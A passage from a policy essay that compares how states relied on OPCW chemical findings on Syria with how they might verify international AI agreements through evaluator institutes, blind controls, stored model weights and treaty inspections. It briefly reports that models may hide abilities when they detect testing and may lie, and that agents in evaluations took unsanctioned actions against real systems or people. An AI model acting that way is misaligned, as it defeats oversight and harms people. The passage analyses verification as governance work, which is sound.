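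A government that raises this legal objection does not have to assess the evidence, because if the team should not exist, it does not matter whether its chemistry is sound. The objection is respectable, though weaker than the case for the mandate, and some delegations no doubt hold it sincerely. It also suits governments that do not want to accuse a friendly state.

In 2023 the United Arab Emirates warned the Security Council that the new measures would worsen the humanitarian situation in Syria, particularly through their effect on chemicals with civilian uses. Brazil told the same meeting that the decision went against the OPCW's mandate and that the organisation faced a "crisis of credibility" (United Nations).

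The politics changed after Assad fell. In November 2025, a draft on restoring Syria's rights had 44 co-sponsors, according to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). They included the United States, Britain and France, but also Pakistan and Armenia, which had voted against the suspension, and Jordan, Lebanon, Sudan, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, which had abstained. When the Council restored the rights in July 2026, 66 states co-sponsored the decision (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)); DW reported 67. Inspectors had much better access by then, so the evidence had changed too. But many of these governments had disagreed for years over the Secretariat's reports, and they agreed on restoring Syria's rights once the accused government was gone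 and nobody had to defend it.

### What states use instead of a laboratory

#### Allies and outside experts

The easiest substitute is an ally's assessment. France sponsored the draft decision to suspend Syria and circulated a national paper alongside it. A paper like this can draw on satellites, intercepted communications and informants that most governments lack. But the state offering the information usually also wants the recipient's vote. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical weapons, but the search teams that followed found only a small number of old munitions. A government that relies on an ally also tends to adopt the ally's errors, and several allies that share intelligence may appear to confirm one another when they are repeating the same source.

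Open-source investigators, who work from published videos, photographs and satellite images, show their reasoning, so a foreign ministry with no chemists can follow it and check the locations. But they rarely have samples, and they often use the same videos as the OPCW, in which case their agreement with an OPCW report adds less evidence than it seems to. They may also disagree with each other, as in the Douma dispute, when Bellingcat and a group of academics drew opposite conclusions from the leaked documents. A government without experts had no obvious way to choose between them except by their politics.

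University scientists can help a government to read a report. Some of them address the Conference, where 21 non-governmental organisations spoke in the 2020–21 session, including the Harvard Sussex Program, Bradford University, and research institutes from India and Pakistan. But a short speech to the plenary cannot replace a review of the evidence, and outside academics normally cannot see the confidential annexes. A government would do better to obtain clearance for one chemist from a national university and have that person read the annex. This is probably the cheapest useful improvement available to most member states.

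#### Help from inside the OPCW

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who advise the Director-General on science and technology. It can explain what a method can prove, such as how much weight a match between impurities deserves. A delegation could use that explanation to judge a report itself. However, the Board does not review the findings in individual cases. Because it advises the head of the Secretariat, a government that distrusts the Secretariat may also not regard the Board as an outside check.

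Some governments may be reassured by having their own nationals on the staff, since a mixed team makes it harder for one bloc to slant a finding unnoticed. But confidentiality rules forbid staff to brief their governments on a case, and anyone who did so would damage the independence that gives the findings their value. After returning home, former officials can give their foreign ministry more general help, such as explaining how inspectors seal a sample or what a normal custody record looks like.

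#### Questions about procedure

A delegation that cannot assess a mass spectrum can still ask who held a sample, whether the accused state had a chance to reply, and whether the Conference is following its own rules. Brazil raised the last question in November 2025, when a new draft did not mention the Conference's 2021 decision setting conditions for restoring Syria's rights. Brazil (2025) asked for an explicit reference to that decision because it suspected that the sponsors wanted the Council to drop the conditions quietly. When the sponsors refused, Brazil withdrew its amendments and dissociated itself from the consensus, although it said it looked forward to Syria's return.

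Brazil had a designated laboratory by then, but it did not need chemical analysis to hold the Conference to criteria that the members had agreed before they knew who would benefit. Holding to such criteria protects well against deciding a case by sympathy.

In March 2026, after the undeclared gas cylinders vanished near Aleppo, Algeria assessed Syria's response using the Director-General's report and letters between Syria and the Secretariat. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Salima Abdelhak*, Abdelhak (2026) said the disappearance might raise concerns about transparency, but judged that Syria had replied in good faith and supported restoring its rights. She could compare documents from both sides, which is often the most a delegation can hope for. Her assessment did not establish where the cylinders had gone, and her judgement of Syria's good faith rested on correspondence alone.

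Investigators can follow every procedural rule and still be wrong, and governments can use procedural questions to delay a decision they would oppose whatever the evidence. One way to tell whether an objection is a delaying tactic is to ask whether the government has named a change that would satisfy it. Brazil asked for two amendments and said it could accept the draft's existing text on one of them. Pakistan said in 2021 that it would support nothing that flowed from the attribution team, so no improvement in the team's methods could have won its vote.

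### Whether dependence harms small states

A critic could argue that the arrangement is unfair to small states, which pay contributions and share responsibility for decisions but cannot check the findings used to make them. If the Secretariat made a serious mistake, dozens of governments might endorse it in good faith. They would also bear some of the consequences, since the 2023 measures asked all members to restrict trade in certain chemicals, which may hurt a small exporter more than a large one. Bloc voting adds to the problem, because blocs can more easily recruit a state that has no view of its own.

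The usual reply is that a trusted common body frees small states from relying on the great powers. Because of the Secretariat, Ecuador and Zambia could vote on a report from a body that answers to all 193 members, instead of having to choose between a French intelligence paper and a Russian denial. They could also read the analysis in the annex if they had someone who could understand it. Brazil's statement supports this reply because it bases its conclusion on international investigators' reports and cites no government's intelligence.

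The reply is strong for the identification of sarin, which rests on laboratory work, and weaker for the naming of an air force unit, which rests partly on information from unnamed governments. In the second case, a small state still depends on the intelligence of larger ones, although the Secretariat has at least compared it with other evidence. The reply would be more convincing if the Secretariat named the countries that supplied information or published how many independent sources support each step.

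Pakistan and other critics would replace the present system by leaving attribution to the Security Council, which has only 15 members. Its five permanent members all have designated laboratories, and each can veto an investigation, as Russia did in 2017. In the Conference, by contrast, states without a laboratory accounted for 116 of the 136 votes and abstentions recorded in April 2021, and together they could have blocked the suspension.

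## What AI agreements could ask of states that cannot test AI systems

In the Syria votes, most governments relied on chemical analysis they could not do themselves. An agreement to limit advanced AI would put even more governments in that position, because fewer can test AI models than can analyse a nerve agent. Most of those able to test models need the developer's permission to do so.

### Who can test advanced AI models

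*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions outside the United States and China govern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates such models. Including the American centre brings the total to twelve, half the number of states with an OPCW-designated laboratory, not counting any in China. Of the eleven, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can measure a model and report the result, but they cannot make the developer change it.

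| Government | What it tests | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Unreleased models from the five major American developers | Voluntary agreements |
| Britain | Models that developers choose to submit | Voluntary; its institute has no mandate in law |
| European Union | Models that pose a "systemic risk" | Developers must test them by law, and the AI Office can fine developers |
| Japan | AI systems that the government buys | Conditions of purchase |
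| Singapore | Publishes test methods and has said it will test the most advanced models itself | No duty on developers |

The American centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CIO Dive, these agreements allow tests before and after release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements.

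Other governments have little basis for judging this centre's results. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House finalised a framework for testing the most advanced models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). OPCW staff, by contrast, may not take instructions from any government, and anyone can look up how the OPCW's laboratories performed in their tests.

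The American government can also influence which other governments test a model. It asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and later reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Countries with less influence could hardly expect better treatment than Britain, a close ally with an experienced institute.

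Africa and Latin America have very little capacity to test AI systems. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require evaluations, but Schwab and colleagues found that none had passed, and that Peru and South Africa had no provisions on evaluating general-purpose models. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the auditing organisation Eticas found very few documented outside audits of AI systems from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia.

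### What the institutes have tested together

The main international forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), the members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China, India, Russia and all Latin American countries are outside the network.

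Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run at least three joint exercises. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three standard sets of questions, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and exam subjects in several languages. The network reported that the teams met weekly, recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, and discussed how their methods affected the results. This is the nearest AI equivalent to sending one sample to several laboratories, but it was an easy case because anyone can download Llama and the questions did not test for dangerous capabilities.

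A later exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Kenya took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, this one on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

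These exercises were meant to develop better methods, not to check whether anyone had kept a promise. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and chose to focus on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. It has since issued a guide to good practice for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The American centre said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). Kenya probably gains know-how from membership, but not access to unreleased models.

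### Who would verify an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

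The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run, wherever it took place. The technical body would pass everything it learned to those two governments. Other states in the treaty would see sensitive information only if the Council invited them to its discussions.

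Dependent states would therefore have to believe the United States and China. If the two rivals agreed that a third country was complying, that would be fairly convincing, because they would be unlikely to cover for the same country. The arrangement is much weaker when one of the two is the suspect. The draft borrows the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, which lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another. The Convention allows such an inspection unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, but the draft requires the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still watch the other through its own intelligence services, but other members could not check what those services reported.

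Every member would also have to declare its chip clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days, admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours and set up an agency to enforce a ban on certain research. Most of this would cost little for a country with few chips, and the Council's members would pay the regular budget. But such countries would have no vote on the rules. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt can work only if it covers all countries, which would give these countries some bargaining power before they join.

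In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Several countries could jointly vet the hardware, which would help states that trust none of the others. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the hardware until researchers solve a number of technical problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that the mechanisms on which international proposals depend are not yet good enough.

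An agreement signed soon would thus rely heavily on testimony and intelligence, the evidence that outsiders found hardest to check in Syria. Baker and colleagues themselves call national intelligence "harder for third parties to verify". Inspections could partly make up for this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This would suit dependent states, because an observer from a country with no AI industry can still watch inspectors count and seal machines.

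A third approach would give the work to an international staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the institutes' network and the international AI summits could eventually lead to an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments would then have to trust an organisation, as they have to trust the OPCW. But the paper treats inspections as a distant goal and notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the IAEA was founded.

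For a dependent state, the choice of which countries staff such a body may matter more than any of the technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions one with representatives from "certain signatory countries" and leaves the choice of countries to politicians. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of verification systems that the Global South "can use but cannot govern".

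### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, governments had to decide how much to trust an AI-related finding that most of them could not examine. The finding concerned encryption rather than treaty compliance.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist quantum computers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would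 not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the American government. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

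| Claim | What an outside government could check |
|---|---|
| Some encryption in current use has a mathematical weakness | Nothing directly, because nobody named the algorithms or the method |
| The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards | That those standards rest on different mathematics, but not that the weaknesses stop there |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Only whether attacks appear |
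| The two companies made their findings separately | Nothing |
| The companies will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | Partly, since anyone who connects to a public server can see which encryption it offers |

Two companies, the American government and the British agency all vouched for the discovery, but an outsider should not count them as four independent witnesses. Both companies are American and had consulted closely with the American government about what to disclose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the government and the companies as coordinating to calm fears about encryption. The British agency's confirmation is strong evidence if British mathematicians worked through the argument themselves, but it adds little if they relied on the American briefing. The companies also did not say that they had found the same weakness, and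 two different discoveries would not confirm each other.

Anthropic had caused confusion with a separate publication on 30 November, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the standards intended to replace today's encryption. Within three days, governments heard about both this attack and a warning to adopt the same standards faster. They could at least ask a mathematician to read the papers on the attack, because Anthropic had published them.

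Secrecy was the only obstacle to checking the other discovery. A mathematician can check an argument by reading it, whereas a chemist needs part of the sample to confirm a finding of sarin. The companies had a good reason to withhold their argument, since publishing it could have helped attackers. But information can be shared without being fully published, as it was after the Salisbury poisoning, when every OPCW member could read a classified report that named the chemical.

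The companies could also have demonstrated the weakness without revealing how it worked. An outside government could create an encryption key, keep the secret part and ask the companies to recover it. They would have almost no chance of succeeding by luck. But the test would reveal which algorithm was weak, so the government would have to keep the result secret. And if the weakness makes an attack easier but still impractical, the companies could break only a shortened key, which proves less.

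Many governments could decide what to do without settling the question. If moving to new encryption early costs c, and staying with broken encryption would cost L, moving early is worthwhile when the probability of a real weakness is greater than c/L. If the loss would be twenty times the cost, a probability of just over 5% is enough. Britain's agency kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but said that it was not optional. A government can follow such advice without much trust in its source, but accusing another state of breaking an AI agreement would require much stronger evidence.

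### How the laboratory safeguards would carry over

The OPCW makes its chemical findings more credible by splitting samples, hiding controls among them, using two laboratories, publishing test results and letting any member's laboratory seek designation. Each of these measures has a possible counterpart in an AI agreement.

#### Split samples

In an OPCW inspection, the inspected state may keep a portion of each sample for its own analysis. The AI counterpart would be a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. One advantage of weights is that copies are identical and testing does not use them up, whereas portions of a soil sample differ and are consumed by analysis. Evaluators can confirm that they have the same file by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, short strings of characters that change if any part of the file changes.

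A model's owner controls access to it. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without paying and perhaps remove its safeguards, so developers have good reason to limit evaluators to sending questions to a model on the company's own computers. An evaluator then cannot be sure that the company's customers or staff use the same model. Even if the weights are the same, the results may not apply to the finished product, because developers add instructions, filters and tools. As with the soil from Khan Shaykhun, the analysis may be sound while the origin of the sample remains in doubt.

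Models with published weights are the exception, because any government with enough computing power can examine them without asking permission. Llama 3.1 405B, which the institutes tested in 2024, has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes. By the figures in the draft treaty, sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025 could run the model. That cluster would also be just small enough not to be monitored under the treaty.

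#### Blind controls

To copy the OPCW's blind controls, an organiser could give evaluators three unlabelled models: the one under investigation, one trained to have a dangerous ability, and one that lacks it as far as anyone knows. If the evaluators missed the planted ability, governments should not be very reassured that they found nothing dangerous in the model under investigation.

The results would also give a rough measure of the evaluators' reliability. Even if evaluators found the planted ability in all 20 of 20 independent trials, they could still be missing such abilities up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

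However, evaluators might recognise a well-known model by its style, which would spoil the blinding. A planted ability may also be easier to find than one that emerged in ordinary training, and building a dangerous model for an exam is itself risky. The most serious problem, which chemists do not face with sarin, is that a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to users. If the model under investigation concealed an ability while the control model did not, the evaluators would assess the control correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model under investigation.

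#### Two laboratories

Two institutes could test the same model separately, but if they shared methods they would make the same errors, and the correlation in the two-laboratory formula would be high. In the institutes' first joint exercise, the three teams met every week and compared their choices, so they could learn why their results differed, but this also made them less independent. For a disputed finding, it would be better for the teams to agree beforehand on what to measure, work separately, and exchange methods only after submitting their results.

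They should also use different kinds of test. One team could question the model directly, and another could measure whether people with the model's help do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Schwab and colleagues found this second kind, called human uplift testing, in only two of the 136 evaluation provisions they studied.

An agreement also should not require both teams to find a dangerous ability before the finding counts. If each team has a 70% chance of finding an ability that exists, and their errors are independent, at least one team will find it 91% of the time, but both will find it only 49% of the time. A team that reports a dangerous ability can reduce the risk of relying on its finding alone by recording how it got the model to show the ability, so that others with the same access can try to repeat the result.

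#### Published competence tests

An AI version of the proficiency test would give evaluators unfamiliar models with planted abilities, set a deadline and publish the scores. A dependent state could then see which institutes were good at which kind of test.

However, test questions can leak into the data that developers use for training. A model may then answer from memory, and the test would no longer measure its ability. The OPCW can publish its answers because the next test uses different chemicals. The organiser of an AI test would have to keep preparing new questions and models, at considerable expense, or keep the old ones secret. It could still publish each institute's score.

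The OPCW's scoring penalises false positives most severely. An exam for AI evaluators should probably penalise misses more heavily than the OPCW does, because evaluators can often expose a false alarm by repeating the test, while a dangerous ability that everyone misses stays hidden.

It is also unclear what passing or failing a test should mean for the model. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions requiring safety tests set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Without these, even excellent evaluators who gave identical scores could disagree about whether a country had broken the agreement.

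#### Designation open to any member

Any OPCW member state may nominate a laboratory, and one from Pakistan must meet the same standard as one from Sweden. An AI agreement could likewise keep a list of evaluators, open to any member state's institute that passes a qualifying exam.

But passing would be of little use to evaluators who had no right to test anything. Inspectors can take chemical samples because states have agreed in a treaty to let them. Most AI evaluators can test only what companies choose to submit. An AI agreement would therefore have to oblige each member to make its developers let designated evaluators test their systems.

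Developers would object that every additional evaluator creates another opportunity for theft, and could add that testing itself can be hazardous. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These are good reasons to demand security standards, but not to exclude a country that meets them. A shared, guarded test site would reduce both risks, because evaluators could test the model there without taking a copy home.

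### What dependent states could negotiate for

#### Funded places in evaluator tests

Rich members could pay for institutes in poorer countries to train for and take the exams. The cost would include computing time, several years of salaries, and help after an institute qualifies.

The evidence on support for chemical weapons laboratories is mixed. Nigeria's laboratory improved greatly during the British-funded project, but Kenya's is still far from qualifying, and Algeria's lost its designation soon after its mentoring ended. States that cannot test AI systems should therefore ask for support that lasts through a fixed number of tests, rather than a year at a time. They could also ask for training places for people who will never run a test but need to judge a report, which would cost much less than supporting a laboratory. Brazil, for example, formed its view of the Syrian attacks by reading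 reports, before it had a designated laboratory.

#### Sealed evidence

Verifiers could store a copy of a disputed model, along with the questions, settings and complete answers from the tests, so that others could examine them later. They would publish the fingerprint of each file immediately, so that any member could confirm years later that nobody had altered the archive. The agreement would specify when the archive could be opened, for example after ten years or at the request of a third of the members.

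Storage would cost very little, since 810 gigabytes fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting it would cost far more, because a thief could use the model. It would be safer to encrypt the file and divide the key among several countries, so that no single country could open it. This would protect the archive only as long as the encryption held, and the December discoveries are a reason to choose it carefully.

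The chemical weapons record strongly supports this request. Nobody can re-examine the lost gas cylinders from Douma, but chemists can still assess the published analyses of tissue from a victim of the 2013 sarin attack. Of the five requests, this one probably offers the most for the resources it takes, because it gives a state with no evaluators today a chance to check a finding once it has some.

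#### A say in choosing evaluators

At the OPCW, the Director-General alone chooses the laboratories. An AI agreement could let the accused state and its accuser each strike some evaluators from a list, with two of the rest chosen by lot. If each side could strike three names, a list of ten would leave at least four evaluators, but a list of five could leave none. Letting states strike names would also cause delay and sometimes exclude the best evaluator. The draft treaty already gives both the state requesting a challenge inspection and the state being inspected a say over the team. Dependent states could ask for one member of each team to come from a third country.

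Such a rule would have addressed some complaints about Syria, including the suspicion that no Russian, Chinese or Iranian laboratory had analysed the Douma samples. But it might not have changed many votes, because alliances influenced them much more than laboratories did.

#### Published dissent

Verifiers who disagree with a finding could have the right to attach their reasons to it, identified by a code number if they need protection. This would cost little, but it could be very damaging politically, because an accused state would quote every dissent, however weak, and verifiers might spend time writing for the public instead of resolving their differences. Requiring the majority to answer each technical point would help readers judge how serious a disagreement was.

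The OPCW's experience supports giving inspectors a right to publish their dissent. Its inspectors' doubts about Douma reached the public through leaks, and a government without engineers would have learned more from a dissent and a reply in the same document. An AI agreement may need this right even more if its verifiers come from a few powerful governments, because staff who report to the White House or to Beijing could face pressure to agree.

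*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests regular reviews of each country's compliance, drawing on a World Trade Organization procedure in which members question one another about their trade policies. Dependent states could use such a review to raise a dissent and ask for an answer, but the review could not establish who was right.

#### Pooled regional expertise

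African or Latin American countries could share one centre. The $500,000 cluster would be enough for models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and salaries would probably soon cost more than the chips. Kenya could share what it learns in the institutes' network. Five Latin American states gained negotiating experience by helping to draft the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. No African country took part, according to Schwab and colleagues, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers only after others had settled the text.

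A regional AI centre could examine any published model, whereas a regional chemical laboratory rarely has a sample to check. Sharing a facility may therefore work better for AI than it has for chemistry. The centre could also read other evaluators' reports for all its members, as one chemist can for a single government.

The members would still have to trust the host, which would be hard for rivals such as Algeria and Morocco. A centre with staff from several countries and no single owner would reduce this problem, though its members could still disagree about what to investigate.

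### Whether AI changes too fast for the comparison

Sarin is the same compound today as it was in 2013, and chemists can compare a sample with a pure standard, whereas AI models improve every few months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If an institute took 18 months to qualify, the minimum for an OPCW laboratory, that amount would fall to about a fifth in the meantime. On this view, a qualifying exam would be out of date before anyone passed it, as would a test result before anyone voted on it.

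Fast change in AI affects what evaluators test for much more than how they make a result trustworthy. Fingerprints, blind controls, separate teams and recorded dissent would work in the same way for next year's model. The OPCW also changes the chemicals in each proficiency test, and the participating laboratories also fall behind. Six years after the Salisbury poisoning, many of them missed a novichok's breakdown product. A stored model also stays the same during a dispute, so better methods could reveal in 2030 what evaluators had missed in 2026.

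This reply is convincing for a model that evaluators already have, but it does not help them find one that a government has hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden computing capacity would be the first part of verification to fail as the amount needed for a violation shrank. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, equivalent to about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If a violation needed 10,000 chips today and that number fell by two-thirds each year, it would need only about 14 after six years, fewer than the draft treaty would monitor. The draft's ban on certain research is partly meant to slow this trend.

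As satellites became less useful, verifiers would have to rely more on informants, sales records and intercepted communications. A small state without its own intelligence services could ask how many independent sources supported an accusation and whether the accused had a chance to reply. It would still have to take most of the evidence on trust, as such states did with the flight data from Syria.
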